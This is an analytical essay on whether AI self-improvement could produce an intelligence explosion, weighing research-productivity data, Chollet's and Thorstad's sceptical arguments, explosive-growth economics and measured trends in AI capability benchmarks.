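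But the size of the effect varies widely. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled more than 21 times, a rise of about three-million-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. By contrast, each time the productivity of the whole economy doubles, further growth at the same rate takes about six times as much research effort.

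Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark, and the OECD treats this question as central to the dispute over the paper. The choice of measure greatly affects the result for chips. If we count the transistors that each researcher's work adds to a chip, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold.

The choice of yardstick matters less for new drugs, because Bloom and colleagues counted the drugs approved each year and did not require the number to grow by a constant percentage. The count showed very little trend while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per researcher had fallen to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of it by 2014. American productivity is similar, since Philippon found that it grew by roughly constant yearly increments during decades in which research effort grew many times over. In these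 two cases, step 1 holds on either yardstick.

Even so, some of the decline may come from crowding. Bloom and colleagues mention research suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If nine teams test the same useless molecule, output per researcher falls even if new drugs are no harder to find than before. A system with a fixed number of researchers would then avoid part of the decline.

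### Difficulty against ability

Diminishing returns need not slow progress if each improvement also makes researchers productive enough to offset them. Suppose that doubling chip density takes two years and makes the next doubling 14% harder. If better chips don't make researchers more productive, the next doubling takes almost 2.3 years. If they make researchers 10% more productive, it takes about 2.07 years, so progress still slows, but much less. If they make researchers 20% more productive, it takes only 1.9 years. Each later doubling is then also about 5% shorter than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 40 years, as in hyperbolic growth.

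*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement, both by changing how hard the next improvement is and by making AI more capable, which helps with research. If a 1% improvement raises that speed by a total of p%, then p is the feedback exponent, which the paper calls the total elasticity. In general, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs only if p is greater than 1. The paper's rough estimate of p for current AI research is below 1.

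With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, or 0.8 for chips. Exponential growth requires an exponent of 1, so the technology would need to add only 0.2, which means that each doubling of density would have to increase research effort by about 15%. For the US economy the exponent is −1.6, so each doubling of productivity would have to increase research effort sixfold. Changing the unit can change β a great deal, but it changes the required feedback by the same factor. If we measured chip area instead of density, for example, both numbers might halve, and the comparison between them would stay the same.

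In Chollet's favour, however, chip designers in 2014 worked with vastly faster computers than their predecessors in 1971, and the industry still needed 18 times as many designers. The 14% rise per doubling therefore already reflects the help of better computers. For chip progress to sustain itself, better chips would have to add research effort beyond that help, for example by doing the work of additional researchers. For most of history only people could do that work, and people are expensive to raise and train. Whether AI can do enough of it depends on AI's abilities, which β does not measure.

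### When shrinking gains add up to a ceiling

Even if each round yields less, the total need not have a limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to a total that approaches 1 and never passes it. But gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on also shrink towards zero, and their total eventually passes any level. The sum of 1/3 and 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight and so on, so the total keeps growing by at least another half.

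The second series grows very slowly, passing 5 after 226 rounds and 10 only after about 33,600. A system with such returns has no ceiling, but if each round took a year, nobody could tell that from a lifetime of observation.

The research data fit the second kind of series better than the first. In the equation that Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity falls as a power of the technology's level, so progress by a fixed number of researchers keeps slowing but never stops. By a rough calculation, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and would still have been growing by about 9% a year.

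For the whole economy, the slowdown would be far more severe. With β at 2.6, initial productivity growth of 1.7% a year and no increase in research, productivity would take about 115 years to double and almost 700 years to double again. For most purposes this would amount to a plateau, although productivity would keep rising without a mathematical limit. Large gains are therefore possible in practice only where β is small or the system can increase its own research effort.

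### Chollet's hundred discoveries

In his 2012 essay, Chollet tried to show with a simulation that science gets exponentially harder. The simulated field has 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 points of effort on whichever remaining discoveries give the greatest total impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

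The second researcher contributes 39% as much as the first, and the third 79% as much as the second. Chollet calls this an exponential decrease, but in an exponential decrease each researcher would contribute the same fraction of what the previous one did. At a constant 39%, the third would have contributed only 120.

A different curve follows from his assumptions. The calculation is not in his essay, and it simplifies the researchers' choices by assuming that they take discoveries in order of impact per point of effort, starting with the best. Suppose that they have taken every discovery with a ratio of at least r, where r is 1 or more:

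- A discovery with impact v is among them if it takes at most v/r points of effort. Since effort is spread evenly between 0 and 100, this is true of a share v/(100r) of such discoveries, and they take v/(2r) points on average.
- The average of v² is 10,000/3, because impact is also spread evenly between 0 and 100. Adding up the impact of all the discoveries taken gives I = 3,333/r.
- Adding up their effort in the same way gives E = 1,667/r².
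- Eliminating r gives I = 81.6·√E.

Total impact therefore rises with the square root of total effort. The formula predicts 816 points for the first researcher, 338 for the second and 260 for the third. Chollet's results are 2% to 8% lower, probably because researchers cannot split a discovery to use up their last points of effort. The formula predicts about 130 points for the tenth researcher. If contributions fell exponentially, with each researcher contributing 39% as much as the previous one, the tenth would contribute less than 0.2 points.

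The square root applies until r reaches 1, which takes about 17 researchers. By then they have used a third of all the effort the field can absorb and found two-thirds of its total impact. After that, few discoveries remain, and the 50th researcher finds what little is left. Chollet says that the number of discoveries changes only the scale of the graph. The shape does stay the same, but with a million discoveries the square root would apply to the first 167,000 researchers instead of the first 17.

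With this correction, his explanation of linear progress no longer holds. He argued that exponentially growing resources and exponentially growing difficulty cancel out. But if total impact grows as the square root of total effort, doubling the impact takes four times the effort, and exponentially growing effort quadruples at regular intervals. If the number of scientists grows tenfold every 50 years, Chollet's figure for the twentieth century, total effort quadruples and total impact doubles every 30 years. Progress in his simulated field would be exponential until the pool ran low. It would be linear only if the number of researchers rose by the same amount each year.

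Chollet recognised that new fields open up, as computer science did after the invention of the computer. He modelled these paradigm shifts as a second finite pool, searched in the same way, and concluded that new fields also open up linearly. The same correction applies to this second model.

There is no special reason to trust the square root, which follows from Chollet's choice of evenly spread values. He chose them because he had no data. If easy discoveries were rarer, with the number at each level of effort proportional to that level, impact would initially grow with effort to the power of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Other pools of discoveries would give other exponents, and some would give a genuinely exponential decline.

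### An AI that searches the same pool

Chollet also modelled an AI that does AI research and builds each discovery into itself, so that the more it knows, the faster it makes the next discovery. But he took the exponential decrease from his simulation and assumed that the Nth discovery is worth K/f^N, where f is greater than 1. With f = 2, the discoveries are worth K/2, K/4, K/8 and so on, and the total can never exceed K. An AI a million times faster would approach this ceiling sooner but could not raise it. The plateau therefore follows from his assumption, which the simulation does not support.

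To see what happens without it, let x be the AI's capability and E the total research effort behind it. Suppose that

x = c·E^λ

where λ measures how well effort turns into capability, and that the AI adds effort at a rate proportional to x^k. Then capability grows at a speed proportional to E^(λ−1)·x^k. Since E is proportional to x^(1/λ), the first factor is proportional to x^(1−1/λ), and the feedback exponent is

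p = 1 + k − 1/λ

Growth is exponential if k equals 1/λ and accelerates if k is larger. The table shows the results for λ = 1/2, the value from Chollet's pool, where each doubling of capability takes four times the effort of the previous one.

| k | Research speed after capability doubles | Time for the next doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times as long | Linear (p = 0) |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times as long | Between linear and exponential (p = 0.5) |
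| 2 | 4 times | Equally long | Exponential (p = 1) |
| 3 | 8 times | Half as long | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |

In Chollet's model, the time to the next discovery is inversely proportional to the AI's existing knowledge, so k is 1. With the square-root pool, his AI would make linear progress until it had found two-thirds of the pool, then level off. That is close to what he claimed in 2017, so his conclusion can be right even though the reason he gave for it is wrong.

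But the outcome depends on k. A program that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much work on the same computers, which gives k = 1. To reach k = 2, the same doubling would also have to make each unit of work twice as productive, or bring in enough money to double the hardware. Both are possible, but a program can improve itself without achieving either.

In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet was more careful than the title might suggest. He allowed that an AI's progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and he told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog.

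### Thorstad's case for a slowdown

One can doubt an intelligence explosion without claiming that progress must stop. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that growth would probably slow long before AI became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He does not say that an explosion is physically impossible, but he considers it an extraordinary claim and argues that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it requires that fast growth would continue until AI reached that level.

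Even exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most accounts of an explosion therefore require the growth rate to keep rising.

Thorstad's first obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He grants that AI would cope better than people with the growing mass of knowledge that researchers must master, but the easy ideas would be gone for AI too. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

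How much harder improvement gets depends heavily on β. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings. With the figures for chips, the last doubling would take less than four times as much effort as the first. With the figures for the US economy, it would take more than ten million times as much. A self-improving system could overcome the increase for chips, but overcoming the one for the US economy looks hopeless.

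Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a computation can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects similar bottlenecks outside the computer, because better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power stations, which could not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible bottleneck within AI research, where progress spurts and then stalls if AI speeds up work on one kind of algorithm but not on another that is equally necessary.

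Thorstad's bottleneck argument is the part of his case that comes closest to establishing a true plateau, but a bottleneck produces a ceiling only if it never improves. If the slow component gets 3% better each year, the whole system eventually grows by about 3% a year. Growth can then be exponential, but it can't become explosive while the bottleneck lasts.

Physical limits are the most certain obstacle. When Thorstad wrote, the smallest transistors were only about ten atoms wide. Chips also overheat if too much power runs through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Any other way of improving AI must eventually run into similar limits. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they search.

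Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponentially growing computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

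### His reply to Bostrom

Thorstad uses these points against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a well-known model of an explosion. In that model, intelligence grows at a speed equal to the design effort applied, divided by the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes growth hyperbolic, with p = 2. He justified this assumption on the grounds that computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

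Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant but rose 18-fold. He is right, but if intelligence were proportional to chip density, as Bostrom's example suggests, correcting for this increase would lower the exponent only from 2 to about 1.8, and growth would still be hyperbolic. Thorstad's claim that the model would not produce even exponential growth therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence increases much less than proportionally as hardware improves.

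"Less than proportionally" covers a wide range, though, since it would be true whether a doubling of chip density added 5% to research effort or 80%. With the chip figures, growth accelerates if a doubling adds more than about 15% and slows if it adds less. We can't estimate the real figure from chess ratings, because they measure how often a program wins, and nobody knows how much research an additional 100 rating points would be worth. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the returns to intelligence in research are poorly understood.

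Thorstad's objection to the philosopher David Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. As an example, he said that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also treats intelligence as the same thing as skill at designing machines, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

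### How high the limits are

Nobody in this dispute thinks that growth can continue forever in a finite universe. *Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a supernova comparison to criticize arguments of the form "bounded, therefore harmless" for treating "infinite" and "harmless" as the only two possibilities.

Chollet reasoned in 2012 that there is only so much one can discover about intelligence, which made his conclusion intuitive to him. That premise is surely true, but the finite amount to discover could be slightly more than people know now or a million times more.

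Known engineering limits vary widely in how much improvement they allow. Cunningham and colleagues note that a low-level program already using its hardware at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, whereas other algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude and may have far to go. Similarly, the width of an atom limits how small a transistor can be, but we cannot infer from it how much better the programs that run on transistors could become.

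Slow progress among human researchers is also a poor guide to how much improvement remains possible. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch. Human players had improved slowly over many generations, and an observer might have concluded that they were near the limit of good play. In three days of playing against itself, the program reached a level far above theirs. The players had found most of what their own methods could reach, but much stronger play was possible.

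However, Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are fully known, and a computer can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. A drug trial takes years however clever its designers are, and training a large AI model takes weeks or months. Go shows that people can level off far below what is possible, but not that a machine could approach that limit quickly in most fields.

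The reply to "bounded, therefore harmless" also doesn't answer most of Thorstad's case, because he argues that an explosion is improbable, not that a bound would make it harmless. Not knowing where the ceiling is gives no reason to think it is high. Some advocates of the hypothesis expect AI to reach at least a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. To support that forecast, they need reasons to think that the ceiling is at least that high and that feedback would stay strong enough for AI to reach that level. A sceptic would have to show that one of these conditions fails to rule the forecast out, and the fact that ideas get harder to find is not enough to show this.

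## Whether world output is a fair comparison for self-improving AI

Chollet wrote that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky countered that, "at least with respect to recent history", GDP could not have kept growing unless every input it needs had kept up or people had found ways around the ones that lagged.

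Steady growth in world output refutes the claim that bottlenecks always stop a self-improving system, but bottlenecks could still set its pace. An essential input that grows by 3% a year can hold the whole economy to 3% growth, and output would still grow exponentially.

### How much of the growth came from more inputs

Between 1950 and 2019, world output in Roodman's series grew by about 3.9% a year and population by 1.6%. We can roughly break down output growth by assuming that the number of workers grew as fast as the population and that machines and buildings grew as fast as output, as they eventually do in Solow's model. If capital's share is 0.3, more capital and workers account for about 2.3 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.6 points come from everything else, including better technology and longer schooling.

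Even the remainder depended on growing inputs. People spent more years in school, a trend that cannot continue indefinitely, and research staffs grew much faster than the population. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that American productivity would rise far more slowly if research effort stayed constant.

The economy did, however, build its own machines and pay for its own schools and laboratories, so these inputs seem to belong to the feedback loop. An AI company that sells its product and spends the proceeds on chips is similar. But a program that rewrites itself on the computers it already has cannot grow this way, so only the 1.6 points are relevant to it, and even they overstate what fixed inputs can achieve. The sudden explosion Yudkowsky had in mind is closer to this second case, since nobody can build a chip factory in a few weeks. GDP is much better evidence about a slower process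 in which AI earns money that is spent on more AI.

### The loop through population, and how AI might restore it

One input, labor, did fail to keep up with output. Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable, and in Malthusian times workers were too, because more food meant more surviving children. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson dates the end of this link to about 1880, when birth rates in developed countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. After that, more output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

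*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), puts the break eighty years later. The dates differ because birth rates fell first in the richest countries, while the growth rate of the world's population kept rising until the 1960s.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews three arguments for and nine against "explosive growth", which it defines as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. It also gives a condition for the loop to accelerate growth, starting from an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that each 1% of growth in research effort supports about 0.32% of growth in productivity. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1% and technology stays the same. If reinvestment raises those inputs and research effort by 1%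 a year, output eventually grows by (d + 0.32)% a year. Growth accelerates if d + 0.32 is more than 1, because output then grows faster than the inputs, leaving more to reinvest in the next round.

| Inputs that output can buy | d | d + 0.32 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.3 | 0.62 | Does not accelerate by itself |
| Machines and workers | 1 | 1.32 | Accelerates |

The first row describes an economy after the demographic transition, with the usual share for capital. This is generous, since much of research also needs people, and more output no longer leads to more people. The second row describes AI that can replace workers. Copying every factory along with its workers doubles output, so d is 1. Even if land or other fixed inputs lowered d to 0.7, growth would still accelerate.

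Davidson and Alexander suggest that AI could let people once again turn output into more workers and researchers, by building computers and running copies of AI on them. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues. Alexander's *1960* is more of a conjecture. He labels it "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

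Erdil and Besiroglu argue that economies that depend on human researchers should grow in the long run at roughly the rate their populations can, which is at most about 3% a year. If so, Yudkowsky's graph shows modern GDP growing exponentially at a rate limited by population growth. This supports Chollet's view of the past, but it also suggests that growth would speed up if AI removed that limit.

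Another possible explanation for the end of the acceleration is that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case extra AI workers would help less. Davidson found that, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with the diminishing returns that economists have measured. He thinks the demographic transition was the decisive change. But this result comes from models, and we can't test it against a twentieth century with higher birth rates.

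Copying a program costs almost nothing, but running the copy requires a computer. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that matching it would cost about $15,000 per digital worker at 2023 hardware prices. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year without any improvement in technology. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and they consider explosive growth unlikely at that price. They expect hardware to get cheaper, but their calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that software is as efficient as the brain.

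### Work that AI cannot do

Both arguments require AI that can do nearly all human work. If some tasks still need people, because the tasks are too hard to automate or because customers want a human carer or teacher, output depends on those tasks. The paper calculates how much output would rise if automated work became practically unlimited and everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that remain, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The paper's formula simplifies to

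increase in output = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, nothing can replace the remaining tasks, and the whole gain comes from moving workers to them. With a tenth of the tasks left, ten times as many people do each one, so output rises tenfold.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

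These are one-time gains. A hundredfold increase would support growth of 30% a year for about 18 years, after which the remaining human tasks would determine the growth rate again. If automation took 80 years, the same increase would average less than 6% a year. Unautomated work therefore limits how far output can rise, but whether growth becomes explosive before output reaches that limit depends on how quickly automation arrives.

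I would not put much weight on the largest numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ from studies of how American firms substitute machines for labour. Those studies cover modest changes in the mix of the two, far smaller than the shift to an economy with a thousand times more of some services and no more of others. The calculation also treats automated work as unlimited, but by the paper's own estimate, all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

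### Slow experiments and few precedents

Physical processes also limit how fast research can go. Yudkowsky guessed in his reply that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold if the researchers stayed the same, whereas he expected faster researchers to speed it up fiftyfold. Software experiments might allow gains of that size, but a crop trial still takes a growing season. Davidson lists such experiments among the bottlenecks that growth models ignore, along with mining, transport and the time people need to adjust. He thinks it less likely than not that some bottleneck would prevent growth of 30% a year, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

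Erdil and Besiroglu estimate some physical limits to growth. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and have built on about 1.5% of its habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold before land ran short, even if land were used no more efficiently than now. The speed of building may be a tighter limit. The best precedent they offer is China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for decades, and by about 15% in its best years, while copying methods from elsewhere.

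Davidson answers the objection that 30% annual growth is far outside all experience by pointing out that the same objection would have been wrong twice before. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But these are only two tenfold increases, the first is inferred from the weakest data in the series, and they don't show how likely a third is.

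Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck has the same problem. By their count, growth has sped up about 30-fold since farming began and has met one major bottleneck, population. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold. If they had counted two past bottlenecks, it would give 64%. They settle on a figure well below 40% after looking at land, energy and capital individually.

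Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. Davidson puts the chance at more than one in three under a similar condition. The two estimates are not independent, since Davidson commented on the paper and his employer funded it. In a survey that Davidson cites, economists all thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI, so the survey doesn't directly contradict the two estimates, but it shows how far those estimates are from ordinary economic forecasts.

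### One economy and one AI system

The repaired population loop concerns what AI would do to the economy, whereas Yudkowsky used GDP as an example of how self-improving systems behave in general. For that purpose, the world economy is a sample of one. Its countries trade, copy inventions and suffer the same wars, so counting them separately adds little independent evidence. Kremer's five regions, which were separated by sea, come closest to a proper sample, but they were all human societies.

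An AI that improves AI differs from the world economy in several ways that should affect its growth:

| Difference | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Faster | A trained program can run on any suitable computer, while each person takes about two decades to raise and teach |
| Redesign of the mind itself | Faster | Developers can change a program's code and training, while the human brain has stayed much the same |
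| Dependence on outsiders | Slower | A laboratory buys its chips and electricity from an economy that may grow more slowly |
| Narrow output | Slower | The economy can switch to other products, while AI research has to produce better AI |
| One agent instead of many | Both | Better coordination, but fewer independent attempts |
| Resistance from people | Both | AI is valuable enough to resist a ban, but large data centres are easy to find |

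The narrowness of the output seems to me the most neglected of these. GDP counts anything people will pay for, so an economy short of wheat can still grow by producing more cloth or haircuts, and in the statistics this looks like getting past a bottleneck. A system that lacks good enough training data can't make up for that by getting better at something else. Yudkowsky's inference therefore works much better for a total whose composition can change than for a single ability.

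Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of coordination with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together in an online forum, with four chess masters to lead them. People exchange ideas slowly through speech, and he expects a unified AI to avoid most of the resulting loss. But chess has one board and a clear winner, whereas thousands of firms in an economy can try different solutions to a shortage, and only one has to succeed. Copies of the same AI may all overlook the same solution. An AI laboratory also runs many copies and employs many people, so the contrast between one agent and many is less sharp than it sounds.

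Chollet's third cause was resistance. England tried to stop the spread of its industrial technology by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu use this history to argue that regulation would probably delay AI's effects without preventing them. They concede that advanced AI is easier to regulate because of the computing power it needs, at least until better algorithms reduce the amount.

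Loops also differ in speed. A faster loop has a higher s in the growth equation, but not necessarily a higher p. If s is a hundred times larger, the system goes through a century of growth in a year, but the curve keeps its shape. With p = 0.5, growth that took 100 years to reach 6.25 times the starting level now takes one year, and the growth rate still falls along the way. Copying and fast computers are therefore good reasons to expect AI to improve quickly by human standards. Expecting its growth rate to rise requires evidence that p is above 1 for AI research. World output can't provide that evidence, because its exponent came from farms, families and factories.

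## What the measured progress of AI shows

The feedback exponent for AI research has to come from data on AI, and the two best-known series seem to show different shapes of progress. Since 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially.

METR tests AI systems on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. An AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.)

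The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year.

### The same progress on different scales

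Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the horizon doubled almost six times and the index rose by 24.2 points, so each doubling corresponded to about four points. At that rate, a rise of 14 to 15 points a year means that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months. This fits METR (2026), where one of the original horizon study's main authors estimates that the horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study was published, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The straight line and the exponential therefore largely describe the same progress on two different scales, neither of which is the true one.

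The choice of scale can produce absurd numbers. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, because their equations work with percentages. On that scale, AI becomes more than a million times as capable every year. This definition doesn't affect their condition for acceleration, which stays the same when capability is rescaled in this way.

Benchmark scores, by contrast, must level off because they cannot pass 100%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems. The test leaves room for a rise of only 2.4 more percentage points, however much AI improves.

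The steep part of such a curve can also mislead. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) points out that laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new training data that looks almost identical to the test questions. A score that rises sharply within a year may therefore reflect developers' focus more than general improvement in AI.

Ord explains that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's set. The AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another AI could be far more capable. He concludes that the horizon is probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion.

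### Acceleration and the search for a plateau

Epoch AI tested whether progress has accelerated on each of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. Because the logarithm has accelerated, the horizon itself has grown faster than exponentially.

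This acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new technique can raise the pace once without any feedback loop. In that case, the index looks much like Philippon's account of American productivity, with two periods of roughly constant yearly gains separated by a break.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from February 2026, argues instead that a plateau is close. METR had fitted S-curves to its data and found that the inflection point, where an S-curve starts to flatten, lay far in the future. The paper fits an S-curve to newer METR data and puts the inflection point in the past. Its more detailed model uses one S-curve for the abilities of base models and another for reasoning. In that model, the base curve passed its inflection point just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September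 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own soon. The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The detailed model fits METR's data better than METR's exponential does, but it has more adjustable parameters and, according to the paper, the comparison is not rigorous. The model's forecast of a plateau also depends on the assumption that no third technique will follow reasoning, which is the usual difficulty with stacked S-curves.

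Later data count against the simpler S-curve. The longest horizon in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so if the horizon itself had already passed that point, the ceiling would be below about 11 hours. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is above that ceiling.

This result is weaker than it looks, because METR's tasks only go up to about 16 hours of human work, and METR says they cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The series therefore became least informative just when a plateau was supposed to appear. METR also warns that many people overstate the precision of its measurements and mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work independently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) reproduces METR's exponential from the public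 data, but criticises the plot and questions how useful horizons are as a measure of capability.

### How much came from larger inputs

Like world output, AI has improved while its inputs grew. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Developers' spending grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of computing available per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year.

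A rough calculation divides the index's gains between more computing power and better algorithms. In Epoch's data, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) goes with 6.5 more points on the index. At that rate, a year's fourfold increase in compute would add 9 points, and a year's threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 7. The total of 16 points is slightly more than the index has gained per year, and over half of it comes from compute. Even the 7 points from better algorithms took a research effort that roughly tripled each year.

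Measured by the index, AI has therefore progressed much as Chollet said science does, with roughly linear results from exponentially growing resources. But the same research produced exponential progress in algorithmic efficiency, which tripled every year.

The split also gives algorithms too much credit if they depend on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved much faster at the largest scales of training than at small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

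C = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and then progress stops. It is also possible that researchers found such algorithms because compute was growing, and would have found others if it had not. Nobody has held hardware fixed for long enough to find out.

Outside investors still finance most of the AI laboratories' spending, although revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. The economic feedback loop, in which revenue from AI funds its further improvement, is therefore only partial so far. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would rise almost ten-thousandfold in a decade, and investors could not sustain that growth for long unless the economy grew much faster.

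Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the speed of progress reveals little about feedback. He defines a reproduction number as the help that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. It is similar to the number of new neutrons per neutron in Fermi's reactor. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effect dies out. In his basic model, more staff and more chips speed up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be fast without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow to notice.

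He also shows that measuring one company at a time could miss the loop. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### The returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research but the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Whenever the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of it. As with computer chips, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the last. In their example, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months if each needs three times as much research as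 the one before, and 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months if each needs only 1.5 times as much.

They summarise this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The AI in this example adds research effort in proportion to its efficiency, so the feedback exponent is p = 2 − 1/r. The table shows the estimates of r they report and the value of p calculated from each.

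| Field | r | Feedback exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) | 1.3 (0.75–1.6) |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.7 |

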